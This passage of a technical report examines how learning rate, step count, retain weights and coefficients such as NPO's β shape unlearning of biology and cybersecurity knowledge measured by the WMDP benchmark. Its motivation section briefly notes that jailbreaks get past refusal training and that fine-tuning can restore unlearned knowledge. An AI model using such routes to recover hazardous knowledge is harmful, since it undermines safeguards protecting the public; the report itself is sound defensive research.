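# Hyperparameter sensitivity in unlearning hazardous knowledge from language models

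## The task, the benchmark and the settings that have to be chosen

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses part of what it learned and keeps the rest. A language model learns by predicting text, and what it learns is spread across billions of numbers called weights. To remove knowledge of one subject, researchers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, on an objective that penalises that knowledge. They have to choose how far each update moves the weights, how many updates to make, how strongly to protect everything else the model learned, and one or two values specific to the method. These settings, which are chosen before training rather than learned from data, are called hyperparameters. Depending on them, the same method can leave a model's knowledge of virology almost untouched or destroy its ability to write a sentence.

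### Why remove knowledge after training

Unlearning research grew out of privacy law. Since 2014 the "right to be forgotten" has let people ask a service provider to delete their data. A provider can delete an email account, but a neural network keeps no separate record of one person that an engineer could delete. An overview on Stanford's AI site traces the field to this difficulty. The exact remedy is to remove the unwanted data and retrain from scratch, which for a large language model means repeating pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which it processes most of its text.

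Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, used unlearning for another purpose, removing knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. They argued that two more familiar safeguards fall short. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat the refusal) get past this, and the knowledge is still in the model. Developers can also filter hazardous texts out before pretraining, but most people who work with a model have no say in that stage, and anyone who can fine-tune the model later may put the knowledge back. Unlearning can be applied last, just before a company serves the model, so that even a successful jailbreak yields little hazardous knowledge. The case for it is much weaker when anyone can download the model's weights, because they can then fine-tune the model themselves. When Li and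 colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on cybersecurity texts, its accuracy recovered.

### What WMDP contains

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) consists of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. It deliberately excludes the most dangerous material. Li and colleagues describe a scale that runs from general science, which a model should keep, to hazards such as a recipe for smallpox or a plan for attacking a power grid. The questions cover knowledge between these extremes, including expert virology, methods for reconstructing viruses, the analysis of compiled software and the discovery of vulnerabilities. The benchmark is called a proxy because this knowledge is a precursor, neighbour or component of the real hazard. A model with a low score probably lacks what an attacker would need. A high score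 is weaker evidence of danger, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The first release was larger, with 4,157 questions, and the Center for AI Safety's page *The WMDP Benchmark* still lists that number. In April 2024 the maintainers removed some cybersecurity questions because they were too long and some biology questions because they had too little potential for misuse, according to the project's notes as mirrored on Ecosyste.ms. Earlier scores therefore come from a slightly different test.

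The questions are for measurement only. For training, Li and colleagues supply separate forget sets, which are texts that represent the knowledge to be removed. The biology set contains the PubMed papers from which the experts drew their questions. For cybersecurity, the team searched GitHub for terms such as "binary exploitation" and "network tunneling", then had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 and kept those rated 9 or higher. Hugging Face's *WMDP Benchmark* collection lists about 24,500 rows for biology and 1,000 for cybersecurity. Because the questions are kept out of training, the benchmark tests generalisation, meaning whether a method can remove knowledge of a whole field after training on samples of it. *EvoMU* (2026) instead uses the biology questions themselves as its forget set, which is an easier task, so its results are not comparable with the others.

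The benchmark includes chemistry questions, but Li and colleagues left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they were unsure that the safety gained by removing chemistry knowledge would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. Most later work has also unlearned biology, cybersecurity or both.

### How the score works, and why the target is 25%

The evaluation software gives the model the question, the four options and the word "Answer:", then reads the score (logit) that the model assigns to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. A higher logit means a higher probability, so the software takes the letter with the highest logit as the model's choice. Accuracy is the share of questions on which this letter is correct. Because the model never writes an answer, even a model that would refuse to answer in conversation gets a score.

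Researchers who tune unlearning methods for WMDP on open models such as Zephyr-7B have no reference copy, trained without the hazardous knowledge, to show how low accuracy should go. Other unlearning benchmarks have a natural reference. In TOFU, researchers first fine-tune a model on facts about invented authors, so they can also prepare a copy that never saw the authors they want to remove. MUSE, built on books and news, offers such copies too, and *SEPS* (2025) uses them to decide when to stop: unlearning ends once the model's performance on the material to be kept falls below the retrained copy's. In WMDP, the hazardous knowledge comes from pretraining, as *ICCU* (2026) points out. To build a reference for Zephyr-7B, the chat model of about 7 billion parameters used for most WMDP results, someone would have to find every relevant text in its pretraining data and repeat the whole run.

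Deleting the two forget sets from the pretraining data would not settle the matter either. *SHRED* (2026) searched them for the longer words in each correct answer and found at least one such word for 92.9% of biology questions but only 46.1% of cybersecurity questions, and many of those matches were coincidences. The test is crude, since an answer without a long word cannot match, but it suggests that models learned much of the knowledge tested by WMDP-Cyber from other texts.

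Chance-level accuracy is used in place of the missing reference. A model that guesses among four options gets 25% right, the figure that *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives for WMDP. At that level, the model's choice of letter carries no information about the right answer. A score well below 25% would be a warning sign, because a model can reliably avoid right answers only if it still has some knowledge of them.

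The target of 25%, which is chance accuracy, is only approximate. People who rated 128 cybersecurity questions for *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) judged that 20 of them did not test dangerous knowledge. A perfectly selective method would leave accuracy on those 20 unchanged. The model in that work, Gemma 2 9B, began at 58%, so its ideal score would be (0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128, or about 30%. Scores near 25% also have a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points on the biology questions and 1.0 on cybersecurity, so a one-point gap between two settings is little evidence that one is better. The test can show unlearning only if the model starts well above chance. In the experiments of *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025), only Llama-3.2-1B did, at about 45%; the other small models already scored near chance.

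### Measuring what the model keeps

A model that produces only noise also scores 25%, so a WMDP result can't be interpreted without a measure of utility, the model's performance on everything it should keep. The standard measure is MMLU, which *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced. It has roughly 14,000 four-option questions over 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Untrained crowd workers scored 34.5% on it, and the paper estimates expert performance at 89.8%. The evaluation software reads answers from the four letters, as it does on WMDP. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B scores 58.1% on MMLU, 63.7% on WMDP-Bio and 44.0% on WMDP-Cyber.

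MMLU averages accuracy over 57 subjects, so it can hide a large loss in one of them. When Li and colleagues unlearned Zephyr-7B with their own method, its MMLU accuracy fell by one point, to 57.1%, while its accuracy on MMLU's virology questions dropped from 52.4% to 25.9%. MMLU is also a poor measure of whether a model can still hold a conversation, so they use MT-Bench as well, a set of multi-turn prompts on which a second language model grades each reply from 1 to 10. One of their comparison runs still scored 51.2% on MMLU, but its MT-Bench score was 1.43, down from 7.33 before unlearning. The model had collapsed, meaning that it had lost fluent or useful output on ordinary prompts, and this barely showed in its multiple-choice accuracy. MT-Bench scores depend on the judge, however. Li and colleagues used a version of GPT-4, whereas *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing the safety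 of fine-tuned models, uses the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so scores from the two should not be compared directly.

### The objective and one update

Most methods minimise a loss with two terms:

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

The forget loss is meant to remove the hazardous knowledge. In gradient-ascent methods it makes the forget texts less probable, in preference-based methods it marks them as bad answers, and in representation-based methods it disturbs the model's internal activations on them. The retain loss, computed on a retain set of texts that represent what the model should keep, limits other changes. The retain weight α sets the balance between the two losses.

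One step goes as follows. The training program draws a small batch of forget texts and a batch of retain texts, runs the model on both, and computes the two losses. It then works out the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction in which the total loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way:

θ_new = θ − η·∇L_forget − η·α·∇L_retain

Here θ is the model's weights and η is the learning rate. Raising η enlarges both terms of the update, while raising α enlarges only the retain term. Some papers put the coefficient on the forget loss and minimise λ·L_forget + L_retain, which is λ times the same objective with α = 1/λ. Under the plain update above, the extra factor of λ acts like a change of learning rate. Under AdamW, which many of these experiments use, it nearly cancels out because AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size.

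*Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a study of representation-based methods, gives an unusually full list of its settings, and they show what a typical run requires.

| Setting | What it controls | Value in *Beyond Forgetting* |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (η) | The size of every update | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Steps | The number of updates before training stops | 500 |
| Batch size | The number of texts behind each update; small batches give noisier gradients | 4 |
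| Retain weight (α) | The strength of the resistance to other change | Grid search |
| Updated layers | The part of the network that may change | One weight matrix in each of layers 5, 6 and 7 |
| Method coefficient | A number inside the forget loss, such as the length of a target vector | Grid search |

A grid search, which tries every combination from a list of candidate values, is hard to avoid because good values do not transfer well between models or methods. Using the same method, Li and colleagues settled on a retain weight of 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, 350 for Yi-34B and 1,600 for Mixtral-8x7B. The spread is wider across methods. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) lists trade-off weights from 0.01 to 11 for eight methods on WMDP. Each forget loss has its own scale, so a weight that has a mild effect in one method may be drastic in another.

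### Sensitivity and the trade-off frontier

Sensitivity is how much forgetting and utility change when one setting changes and all the others stay fixed. It is easiest to see on a plot with WMDP accuracy on the horizontal axis and MMLU accuracy on the vertical. Unlearning should move a model straight left, to 25% WMDP accuracy, without lowering its MMLU accuracy. The two runs below are invented and differ only in learning rate.

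| Invented example | Learning rate | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 64% | 58% |
| Run A | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 56% | 57% |
| Run B | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 27% | 44% |

Changing the learning rate from Run A's value to Run B's moves the model 29 points to the left and 13 points down. Someone who saw only one of the runs would call the method either harmless and ineffective (Run A) or effective and destructive (Run B).

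The learning rate can change which unlearning method scores higher. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared two methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles images as well as text, using identical settings for both. It scored each method by its performance on retained material minus its performance on forgotten material. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the representation-based method RMU scored clearly higher, and KL Min seemed to have no effect. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, KL Min scored higher by a wide margin. The paper partly attributes this to multimodal unlearning being harder than text-only unlearning, so a reversal of that size may not carry over to WMDP.

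Sensitivity also varies by hyperparameter and by task. In *Scrub It Out!* (2025), which removes memorised code from code models, the learning rate strongly affected utility, while the regularisation weights made only minor differences within reasonable ranges. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), which redirects activations while the model runs and leaves its weights unchanged, the choice of layer mattered more on WMDP than on TOFU. With layer and coefficient calibrated, Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP-Cyber fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, while its MMLU score fell by less than a point.

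A single run is weak evidence about a method, so it is fairer to compare methods by their trade-off frontiers. A method's frontier is the best utility it reaches at each level of forgetting, over all settings tried. Here, that means the highest MMLU score among runs with WMDP accuracy at or below a given ceiling. With only the invented runs A and B, a ceiling of 60% gives 57% on MMLU, and a ceiling of 30% gives 44%. If another setting reached 27% on WMDP with 55% on MMLU, Run B would drop off the frontier, and most of its 13-point loss would be due to poor tuning.

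The frontier is measured over all settings tried, so extra runs can raise it but never lower it, and a method whose inventors searched longer has an advantage. To correct for this, *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) tests every method with the same number of configurations, 100, and repeats each with five random seeds, for a total of 500 runs per method. It also adds a weight between the two losses to methods that originally had none. Few groups have the compute to do this for a large model, and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) attributes a substantial part of the practical burden of unlearning to repeated tuning rather than to the unlearning objectives themselves.

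## Gradient ascent: a push that does not fade

Gradient ascent (GA) is the simplest unlearning method, and many later methods were designed to fix its flaws. Ordinary training changes a model's weights to make a text more probable, and GA reverses this on the forget set. It removes knowledge effectively, but nothing in its loss weakens the updates once the model has forgotten a text, so how much else the model forgets depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of steps.

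### The loss and its gradient

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position it gives a probability to every possible next token. Let p_i be the probability it gives to the token that actually comes i-th. Ordinary training minimises the prediction loss, which is the sum of −log p_i over the text. GA minimises the same sum with its sign reversed, averaged over the forget texts:

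L_GA = log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_n

To see how hard this pushes on a single token, take one position and call the logit of the correct token z_c and its probability p. The model turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, p = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Therefore

−log p = −z_c + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative of the first term with respect to z_c is −1. The derivative of the second is exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p again. Together:

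∂(−log p)/∂z_c = p − 1 = −(1 − p)

Ordinary training moves against this gradient, so it raises z_c with a strength of 1 − p. This suits learning because the push is strong while the model is wrong and fades as p approaches 1. GA lowers z_c with the same strength, which works badly because the push grows as the model forgets. A token with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, while a nearly forgotten token with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. The loss also has no minimum at any finite z_c, since log p goes to minus infinity as p approaches zero.

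Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, trace GA's excesses to a factor they call inverse confidence. They write the gradient with respect to the model's weights as (1/p)·∇p, where p is the token's probability, so the factor 1/p grows as the token becomes less probable. When they used GA to make Llama-2-7B forget 5% of the invented authors in TOFU, this factor passed 10¹⁷ at around the 30th step. However, it greatly overstates the push on the logit. The derivative of p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), so the two factors of p cancel and leave a push of 1 − p, which levels off at its maximum of 1 as p falls. This push is still harmful, because the model computes the logit from weights that it also uses for every other text.

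### One token at two learning rates

The simplest possible case has one adjustable number, z, and two options for the next token. The correct token then has probability p = σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and one step of GA is

z ← z − η(1 − p)

Starting from z = 2, where p is 0.88, two learning rates give the following.

| Step | z at η = 0.1 | p at η = 0.1 | z at η = 0.5 | p at η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
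| 0 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 1.73 | 0.85 | −0.69 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 1.18 | 0.76 | −15.1 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | −0.92 | 0.28 | −40.1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

At the higher rate, p drops below 1% by step 29. The remaining 71 steps lower z by another 35 units, even though there is almost nothing left to forget.

A learning rate five times higher moved z fourteen times as far (42.1 units against 2.9). The extra factor comes from the slow start, when p is still high and the push is only about 0.12. If the steps are small, the updates add up to

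z + e^z = 2 + e² − ηT

where T is the number of steps. Once e^z is negligible, the distance travelled is about ηT − 7.4. After that initial delay every step moves z by almost exactly η, so the displacement grows in proportion to the learning rate times the number of steps. Running the lower rate for 500 steps, which gives the same product of 50, takes z to −40.5, almost the same place as 100 steps at the higher rate.

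In a real model, AdamW scales up small gradients, which would shorten the slow start, and changing one token's logit also changes others through the shared weights. Still, the runs that Wang and colleagues measured have a similar shape. At each step, they took the dot product of the gradients of the unlearning loss and the prediction loss on some set of texts to estimate how much the step was changing performance on those texts. Over about 60 steps of GA on Llama-2-7B, most of the damage to retained knowledge came between steps 20 and 40. Before step 20, the gain in forgetting could still exceed the damage. The estimates shrank in the last steps, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the harm was already done, not that the model was recovering. The effect stayed large only in the output layer. They suggest that this layer kept lowering the unbounded loss by rescaling its outputs.

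### Adding a retain term

Gradient difference (GradDiff) combines GA with ordinary training on the retain set:

L_GradDiff = L_GA + α·L_retain

where L_retain is the usual prediction loss on the retain texts. By the derivation above, the retain term raises the logit of a retained token with a strength of α(1 − q), where q is the token's probability. This is close to zero while q is close to 1, and it becomes strong only after unlearning has begun to damage that token. The retain term therefore slows the damage, more so when α is large, but it cannot tell the forget term when to stop. L_retain can never fall below zero, whereas L_GA can fall for ever, so the sum has no minimum either. Any change to the weights that makes the forget texts less probable and leaves the retain texts alone still lowers the total, however far unlearning has already gone. Knowledge that the retain set doesn't sample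 may have little protection at all.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, add that extreme gradients from the GA term can overwhelm those of the retain term. For example, Wang and colleagues tested GA on TOFU with a KL penalty, a retain term that keeps the model's predictions on retained texts close to the original model's. When Llama-2-7B had to forget 5% of the authors, its utility score, which runs from 0 to 1, still fell from 0.63 to zero. With the 1% forget set, which takes about a fifth as many steps, the score fell only to 0.54.

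Yang and colleagues got a utility of 0.53 when they ran GA on the same model and the same 5% of authors, with the same peak learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. But their retain term was the ordinary prediction loss with α = 1, and they let the learning rate decline after the first pass. Either difference might explain the gap, and neither score can represent GA in general.

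### Gradient ascent on WMDP

*Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (Bao, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on Zephyr-7B as baselines for its own method, MAPE-Unlearn. Yang and colleagues ran GA on the same model at a much higher learning rate.

| Zephyr-7B | Learning rate | Steps | Batch size | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
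| Before unlearning (Bao and colleagues) | – | – | – | 64.7% | 44.5% | 58.5% |
| GA (Bao and colleagues) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 4 | 26.8% | 33.0% | 40.8% |
| GradDiff (Bao and colleagues) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 4 | 33.7% | 37.1% | 45.3% |
| GA (Yang and colleagues) | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 125 | 16 | 24.7% | 24.3% | 24.7% |

In the run by Bao and colleagues, GA brought biology accuracy close to chance but lowered MMLU by nearly 18 points. Cybersecurity accuracy was still 8 points above chance when training stopped. More steps would probably have lowered it, but they would also have removed more general knowledge, and the loss doesn't indicate when to stop.

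GradDiff kept 4.5 more points of MMLU than GA, but it also lowered WMDP-Bio by 7 fewer points. For each point taken off WMDP-Bio, GA lost 0.47 points of MMLU and GradDiff lost 0.43, so most of the retain term's benefit came from unlearning less. This comparison covers only one setting, with the two losses weighted equally, and a larger α might do better.

Yang and colleagues used a peak learning rate 27 times higher and batches four times larger, and their model's MMLU score ended at chance level. Its low WMDP scores are therefore not evidence of selective removal. The two groups' set-ups also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the learning rate's effect, but it does show that a result for "GA on Zephyr-7B" means little without the settings.

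MAPE-Unlearn itself freezes 90% of the model's attention heads and filters (the units of its feed-forward layers) and updates only the rest. With GA as the loss, the resulting model scored 27.3% on biology, 31.9% on cybersecurity and 41.5% on MMLU, about the same trade-off as updating all the weights. This required a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷, four times the rate for the full model.

### Weighting the tokens

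Instead of adding a retain term, or as well as adding one, a method can change the forget loss itself by multiplying each token's term by a weight:

L_forget = w_1·log p_1 + w_2·log p_2 + … + w_n·log p_n

If the training program treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient, the push on a token with weight w and probability p becomes w(1 − p). A weight that shrinks as the token becomes improbable can then make the push fade, which doesn't happen in GA. Negative preference optimization has a related effect because it compares the model with its original version.

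Wang and colleagues proposed weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which weights each token by a power of its own probability, w = p^k. (They call the exponent α, but this report uses k to avoid confusion with the retain weight.) At k = 0 every weight is 1 and WGA is plain GA. For any positive k the push is p^k(1 − p), which peaks at p = k/(k + 1) and falls towards zero as p drops further. With k = 5 the peak is at 0.83. In the one-token example with η = 0.5, this exponent brings p from 0.88 to about 0.49 after 100 steps and to only about 0.25 after 1,000, so the number of steps is far less critical than with plain GA. If k is very large, however, only tokens the model predicts with near certainty keep much weight, and those have a small 1 − p, so forgetting stalls. On TOFU, as Yang and colleagues raised the exponent from 0 to 5, models kept more of the retained material and forgot less of the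 target.

Wang and colleagues tuned k and chose 5 for the smaller forget sets and 7 for the largest. On the 5% task, where GA had reduced utility to zero, WGA kept it at 0.64, slightly above the starting value. WGA still removed nearly all of the target text, by their measure of how much the model can reproduce.

SatImp, from Yang and colleagues, multiplies WGA's weight p^k by a second factor, giving w = p^k(1 − p)^m. They had labelled by hand the tokens that carry the meaning of each TOFU answer and found that these tended to be less predictable than the others. The factor (1 − p)^m shifts weight towards such tokens, while p^k still weakens the push on tokens that are nearly forgotten. Setting k to zero removes this fading and, for positive m, concentrates the push on the least probable tokens, including those already forgotten. On TOFU they used k = 5 and m = 1, which puts the greatest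 weight on tokens with a probability of about 0.83.

Entropy-guided token weighting (ETW), the method proposed in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, looks beyond the correct token to the whole predicted distribution. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability: it is near zero when one continuation is almost certain, as often with "the", and high when many are plausible, as with a person's name. Each token's weight is its entropy divided by the average entropy in the text:

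w_i = n·H_i / (H_1 + … + H_n)

ETW adds one coefficient, a temperature T, and divides the logits by T before computing the entropies. At very high T, all distributions become nearly uniform, every weight approaches 1, and ETW reduces to GA. At very low T, nearly all the weight goes to the few positions where the model's two most likely tokens are almost tied. The tuned values on TOFU ranged from 0.7 to 1.5 and were generally higher for larger forget sets.

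| Method | Weight on a token | Added coefficient | At the low extreme | At the high extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 1 | None | – | – |
| WGA | p^k | Exponent k | k = 0: plain GA | Only near-certain tokens count; forgetting stalls |
| SatImp | p^k(1 − p)^m | Exponents k and m | k = 0: no fading; m = 0: WGA | High k: as WGA; high m: weight shifts to improbable tokens |
| ETW | Entropy relative to the text's average | Temperature T | Weight falls on a few near-ties | Plain GA |

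WGA and SatImp reduce the push, but ETW only redirects it towards informative tokens, and this difference matters for sensitivity. ETW's weights always add up to n, the number of tokens, so their average stays at 1 however much the model has forgotten.

### What the weights gain on WMDP

WGA and SatImp did worse on hazardous knowledge than on TOFU. In the Zephyr-7B experiment where GA reduced MMLU to 24.7%, Yang and colleagues ran both methods with the same learning rate and number of steps as GA. Both brought biology accuracy down to chance level, but MMLU also fell, to 29.6% with WGA (at k = 2) and 32.0% with SatImp. The fading push kept MMLU a few points higher than GA did, but general knowledge still collapsed.

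*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* compares methods more fairly, on the smaller StableLM Zephyr 3B. It tunes the balance between forget and retain losses for each method until MMLU accuracy falls from 45.0% to close to 35%, then compares what each method has removed.

| StableLM Zephyr 3B | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 53.0% | 35.8% | 45.0% |
| GA with retain term | 39.8% | 29.8% | 35.1% |
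| WGA | 38.7% | 29.9% | 36.2% |
| SatImp | 40.6% | 31.0% | 35.3% |
| ETW | 36.5% | 29.8% | 35.2% |

The differences are small, the largest being about 4 points between ETW and SatImp on biology. ETW leads GA by about 3 points there, and GA's gaps to WGA and SatImp are within sampling error. (The paper gives SatImp's weight slightly differently, as p^k(1 − p^k).) A well-chosen retain weight removes most of GA's disadvantage, at least on this model and at this rather heavy loss of utility.

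The methods needed very different retain weights to reach that point. Converted from the paper's weights on the forget loss, the values of α were 100 for GA, 33 for ETW, 1 for WGA and 0.09 for SatImp. They differ partly because the pushes differ in size. With k = 5, the WGA push never exceeds 0.067, whereas GA's approaches 1, so a retain weight that suits GA would be too large for WGA. Someone who switches from GA to a weighted loss has to choose the new exponent or temperature and then search for α again.

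Yang and colleagues acknowledge that SatImp remains sensitive to its parameters, as earlier methods were. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* reports tuned values for nine TOFU tasks (three models and three sizes of forget set). The best balance between the two losses varied about sixfold across these tasks for GA and ETW, but about twentyfold for WGA and SatImp. The wider spread may be harmless, if a fading push works across a wider range of weights, or it may mean that each new task needs its own search. The best values alone are not enough to tell which is true.

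## Preference-based losses: a push that fades at a rate set by β

Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps the direction of the gradient-ascent update but shrinks it as the model forgets. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) derives the method from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains chat models on pairs of answers where one is preferred to the other. Unlearning has a text to forget but no preferred answer to replace it, so NPO drops the preferred half of the DPO loss. One coefficient, β, sets how far a text's probability must fall before the update weakens. The right β depends on how long the texts are, which matters on WMDP because its forget sets consist of long passages, while Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on short answers about invented authors.

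### The loss and its weight

Let π be the probability that the model gives to a whole forget text during unlearning, π₀ the probability that the original model gave it, and r = π/π₀. The ratio r starts at 1 and falls as unlearning proceeds. For one text, the loss is

L_NPO = (2/β)·log(1 + r^β)

and the training program averages this over the forget set. Because r^β = exp(β·log r), the chain rule gives

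∇L_NPO = [2r^β / (1 + r^β)]·∇log r = w·∇log π

The last step holds because the original model is frozen, so π₀ is a constant. The remaining ∇log π is the GA gradient from the previous section, so NPO is GA with each text weighted by w = 2r^β/(1 + r^β).

| Probability relative to the original (r) | w at β = 0.1 | w at β = 0.5 | w at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
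| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

When a text has become a hundred times less probable, NPO's push is still 77% as strong as GA's at β = 0.1, but only 2% as strong at β = 1. This relative strength falls to one half when the text's log-probability has dropped by about 1.1/β (r = 3^(−1/β)).

As β approaches zero, r^β approaches 1 for any fixed r, so w approaches 1 and NPO turns into GA. Zhang and colleagues prove this for the gradient, and for the loss up to a constant that doesn't affect training. When β is very large, the push nearly vanishes after the first small drop in r, and forgetting stalls.

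The β treated as normal varies between papers. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) sets β to 0.9, which it calls the default, while *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) searched only between 0.05 and 0.2 for NPO on TOFU. At r = 0.01, a β of 0.9 leaves a weight of 0.03, and the values in that search leave between 0.57 and 0.89, so results reported as "NPO" in two papers may come from methods that behave quite differently.

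### Logarithmic drift

The one-token example from the previous section, restarted at z = 2 with a learning rate of 0.5, shows the weight's effect over time. The table gives z after different numbers of steps.

| Steps | GA | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 0.5 | NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 50 | −15.1 | −10.8 | −5.2 | −3.2 |
| 100 | −40.1 | −19.7 | −7.3 | −4.4 |
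| 1,000 | −490 | −45.6 | −12.5 | −7.0 |

For the first 20 steps, NPO at β = 0.1 is almost the same as GA. Between steps 100 and 1,000, GA moves z by another 450 units, while NPO at β = 1 moves it by less than 3.

The pattern follows from the weight. Write x for log r. Once the token is improbable, the push is close to 2e^(βx), so x changes at a rate of −2η·e^(βx) per step. Starting the clock at x = 0, the solution is

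x = −(1/β)·log(1 + 2βηt)

where t is the number of steps. Each tenfold increase in the number of steps eventually adds about 2.3/β to the drop in log-probability, whereas under GA it multiplies the drop by ten. A mistake in the learning rate or in the stopping time therefore costs much less under NPO, provided that β is large enough for the fade to begin. But the drift never stops entirely. The NPO loss has a floor at zero, and the model reaches it only in the limit where the text has no probability at all.

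Zhang and colleagues prove a more general version for logistic regression, a classifier with one weight per input feature. They measure drift by how far the classifier's logits on the forget examples have moved. This distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under GA, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. The proof assumes plain gradient descent on the forget loss, with no retain term. It also requires at least as many features as forget examples, limits on the size of the inputs and the starting weights, and a learning rate of at most 1 for NPO. Finally, it assumes that the forget examples are nearly orthogonal, so that unlearning one hardly affects another. This last assumption is the least realistic for hazardous biology, since passages about viruses share most of their vocabulary and much of their content.

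AdamW rescales gradients, so it would scale much of the NPO gradient back up if that gradient were the only one and shrank slowly. A retain term helps because AdamW rescales the two gradients together, so the forget push still fades relative to the retain term. NPO's benefit seems to survive this rescaling, at least on TOFU. Fan and colleagues found that the distance between the unlearned model's predictions and the original's grew roughly logarithmically under NPO, and more slowly than under GA. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, which used AdamW on Llama-2-7B, GA's forgetting score on the 1% task peaked at the sixth step and then collapsed, while NPO's levelled off.

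Their synthetic experiments give some idea of how much higher a learning rate the fading push allows. They trained a small classifier, then unlearned 200 examples over 2,000 steps, choosing each method's learning rate by grid search so that training stayed stable. When the forget and retain inputs came from different distributions, they chose 0.005 for NPO and 0.0005 for GA. When the distributions were identical, they chose 0.05 and 0.0001, a 500-fold difference. The chosen β also changed, from 1 in the first case to 10 in the second, so they still had to search over β even though NPO tolerated higher learning rates.

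The fade gives no protection at the start. Since r = 1 before unlearning, w is 1 for every text and every β, and the first step is a GA step. Fan and colleagues found that most weights on TOFU stayed close to 1 during the first pass through the data, and that utility fell more in the early passes than under their own method. If the learning rate is high enough to damage the model within a few dozen steps, β may act too late to prevent the damage.

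### Why β depends on the length of the text

The π in the NPO loss is the probability of the whole text, so log π is a sum over tokens. Suppose that a text has n tokens and that unlearning lowers the log-probability of each by δ on average. Then log r = −nδ, and the weight becomes

w = 2e^(−βnδ) / (1 + e^(−βnδ))

For a given δ, the fade depends only on the product βn, so a longer text has the same effect as a larger β. The next table uses δ = 0.02, which means that each token has become about 2% less probable and the model has hardly forgotten anything.

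| Length of the text | r | w at β = 0.1 | w at β = 0.5 | w at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 512 tokens | 0.00004 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.00007 |

On a 20-token answer, most of the push remains at all three values of β, but on a 512-token passage it has already halved at β = 0.1 and almost vanished at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, the push halves when each token has lost about 42% of its probability on the 20-token answer, but only 2% on the 512-token passage. For the same fade per token on the long passage, β would have to be about 0.004. A value tuned on TOFU's short answers is therefore a poor starting point for WMDP's papers and code documentation. The maximum passage length affects how soon the push fades as well as memory use. Cutting passages at 256 tokens instead of 512 has the same effect on the fade as halving β.

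Length has a second effect in the opposite direction. The gradient of a long text adds up contributions from more tokens, so the push is stronger before it fades. Fan and colleagues combine the two effects in a rough model, which treats the average log-probability per token as a single adjustable number. Solving their equation for the number of steps needed to halve the typical token's probability gives

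t ≈ (2^(βn) − 1) / (2βn²η)

They conclude from the model that NPO unlearns long responses faster than short ones, but this is true only while βn is small. At β = 0.1, a 20-token answer takes less than half as many steps as a 5-token answer, but a 100-token text takes about 14 times as many steps as the 20-token answer, and a 512-token passage about a trillion times as many. A real run won't follow these numbers closely, because AdamW rescales the updates and passages share weights. The model also doesn't predict how much a passage's probability must fall before the language model fails the related WMDP questions. Still, the exponential term suggests that β = 0.1, an ordinary value for short answers, could stop forgetting on long passages almost as soon as it starts.

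This all assumes that the training program sums log-probabilities over tokens, as the published loss requires. Fan and colleagues also read the loss as a sum, since they write the exponent in NPO's weight as β times the length. Averaging over tokens would make the fade independent of length and change the meaning of β. For 512-token passages, β = 0.1 in a program that sums gives the same fade as β = 51 in one that averages. Anyone who copies a value of β from a paper therefore needs to know whether the paper's code sums or averages.

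### SimNPO: no reference model, and an average over tokens

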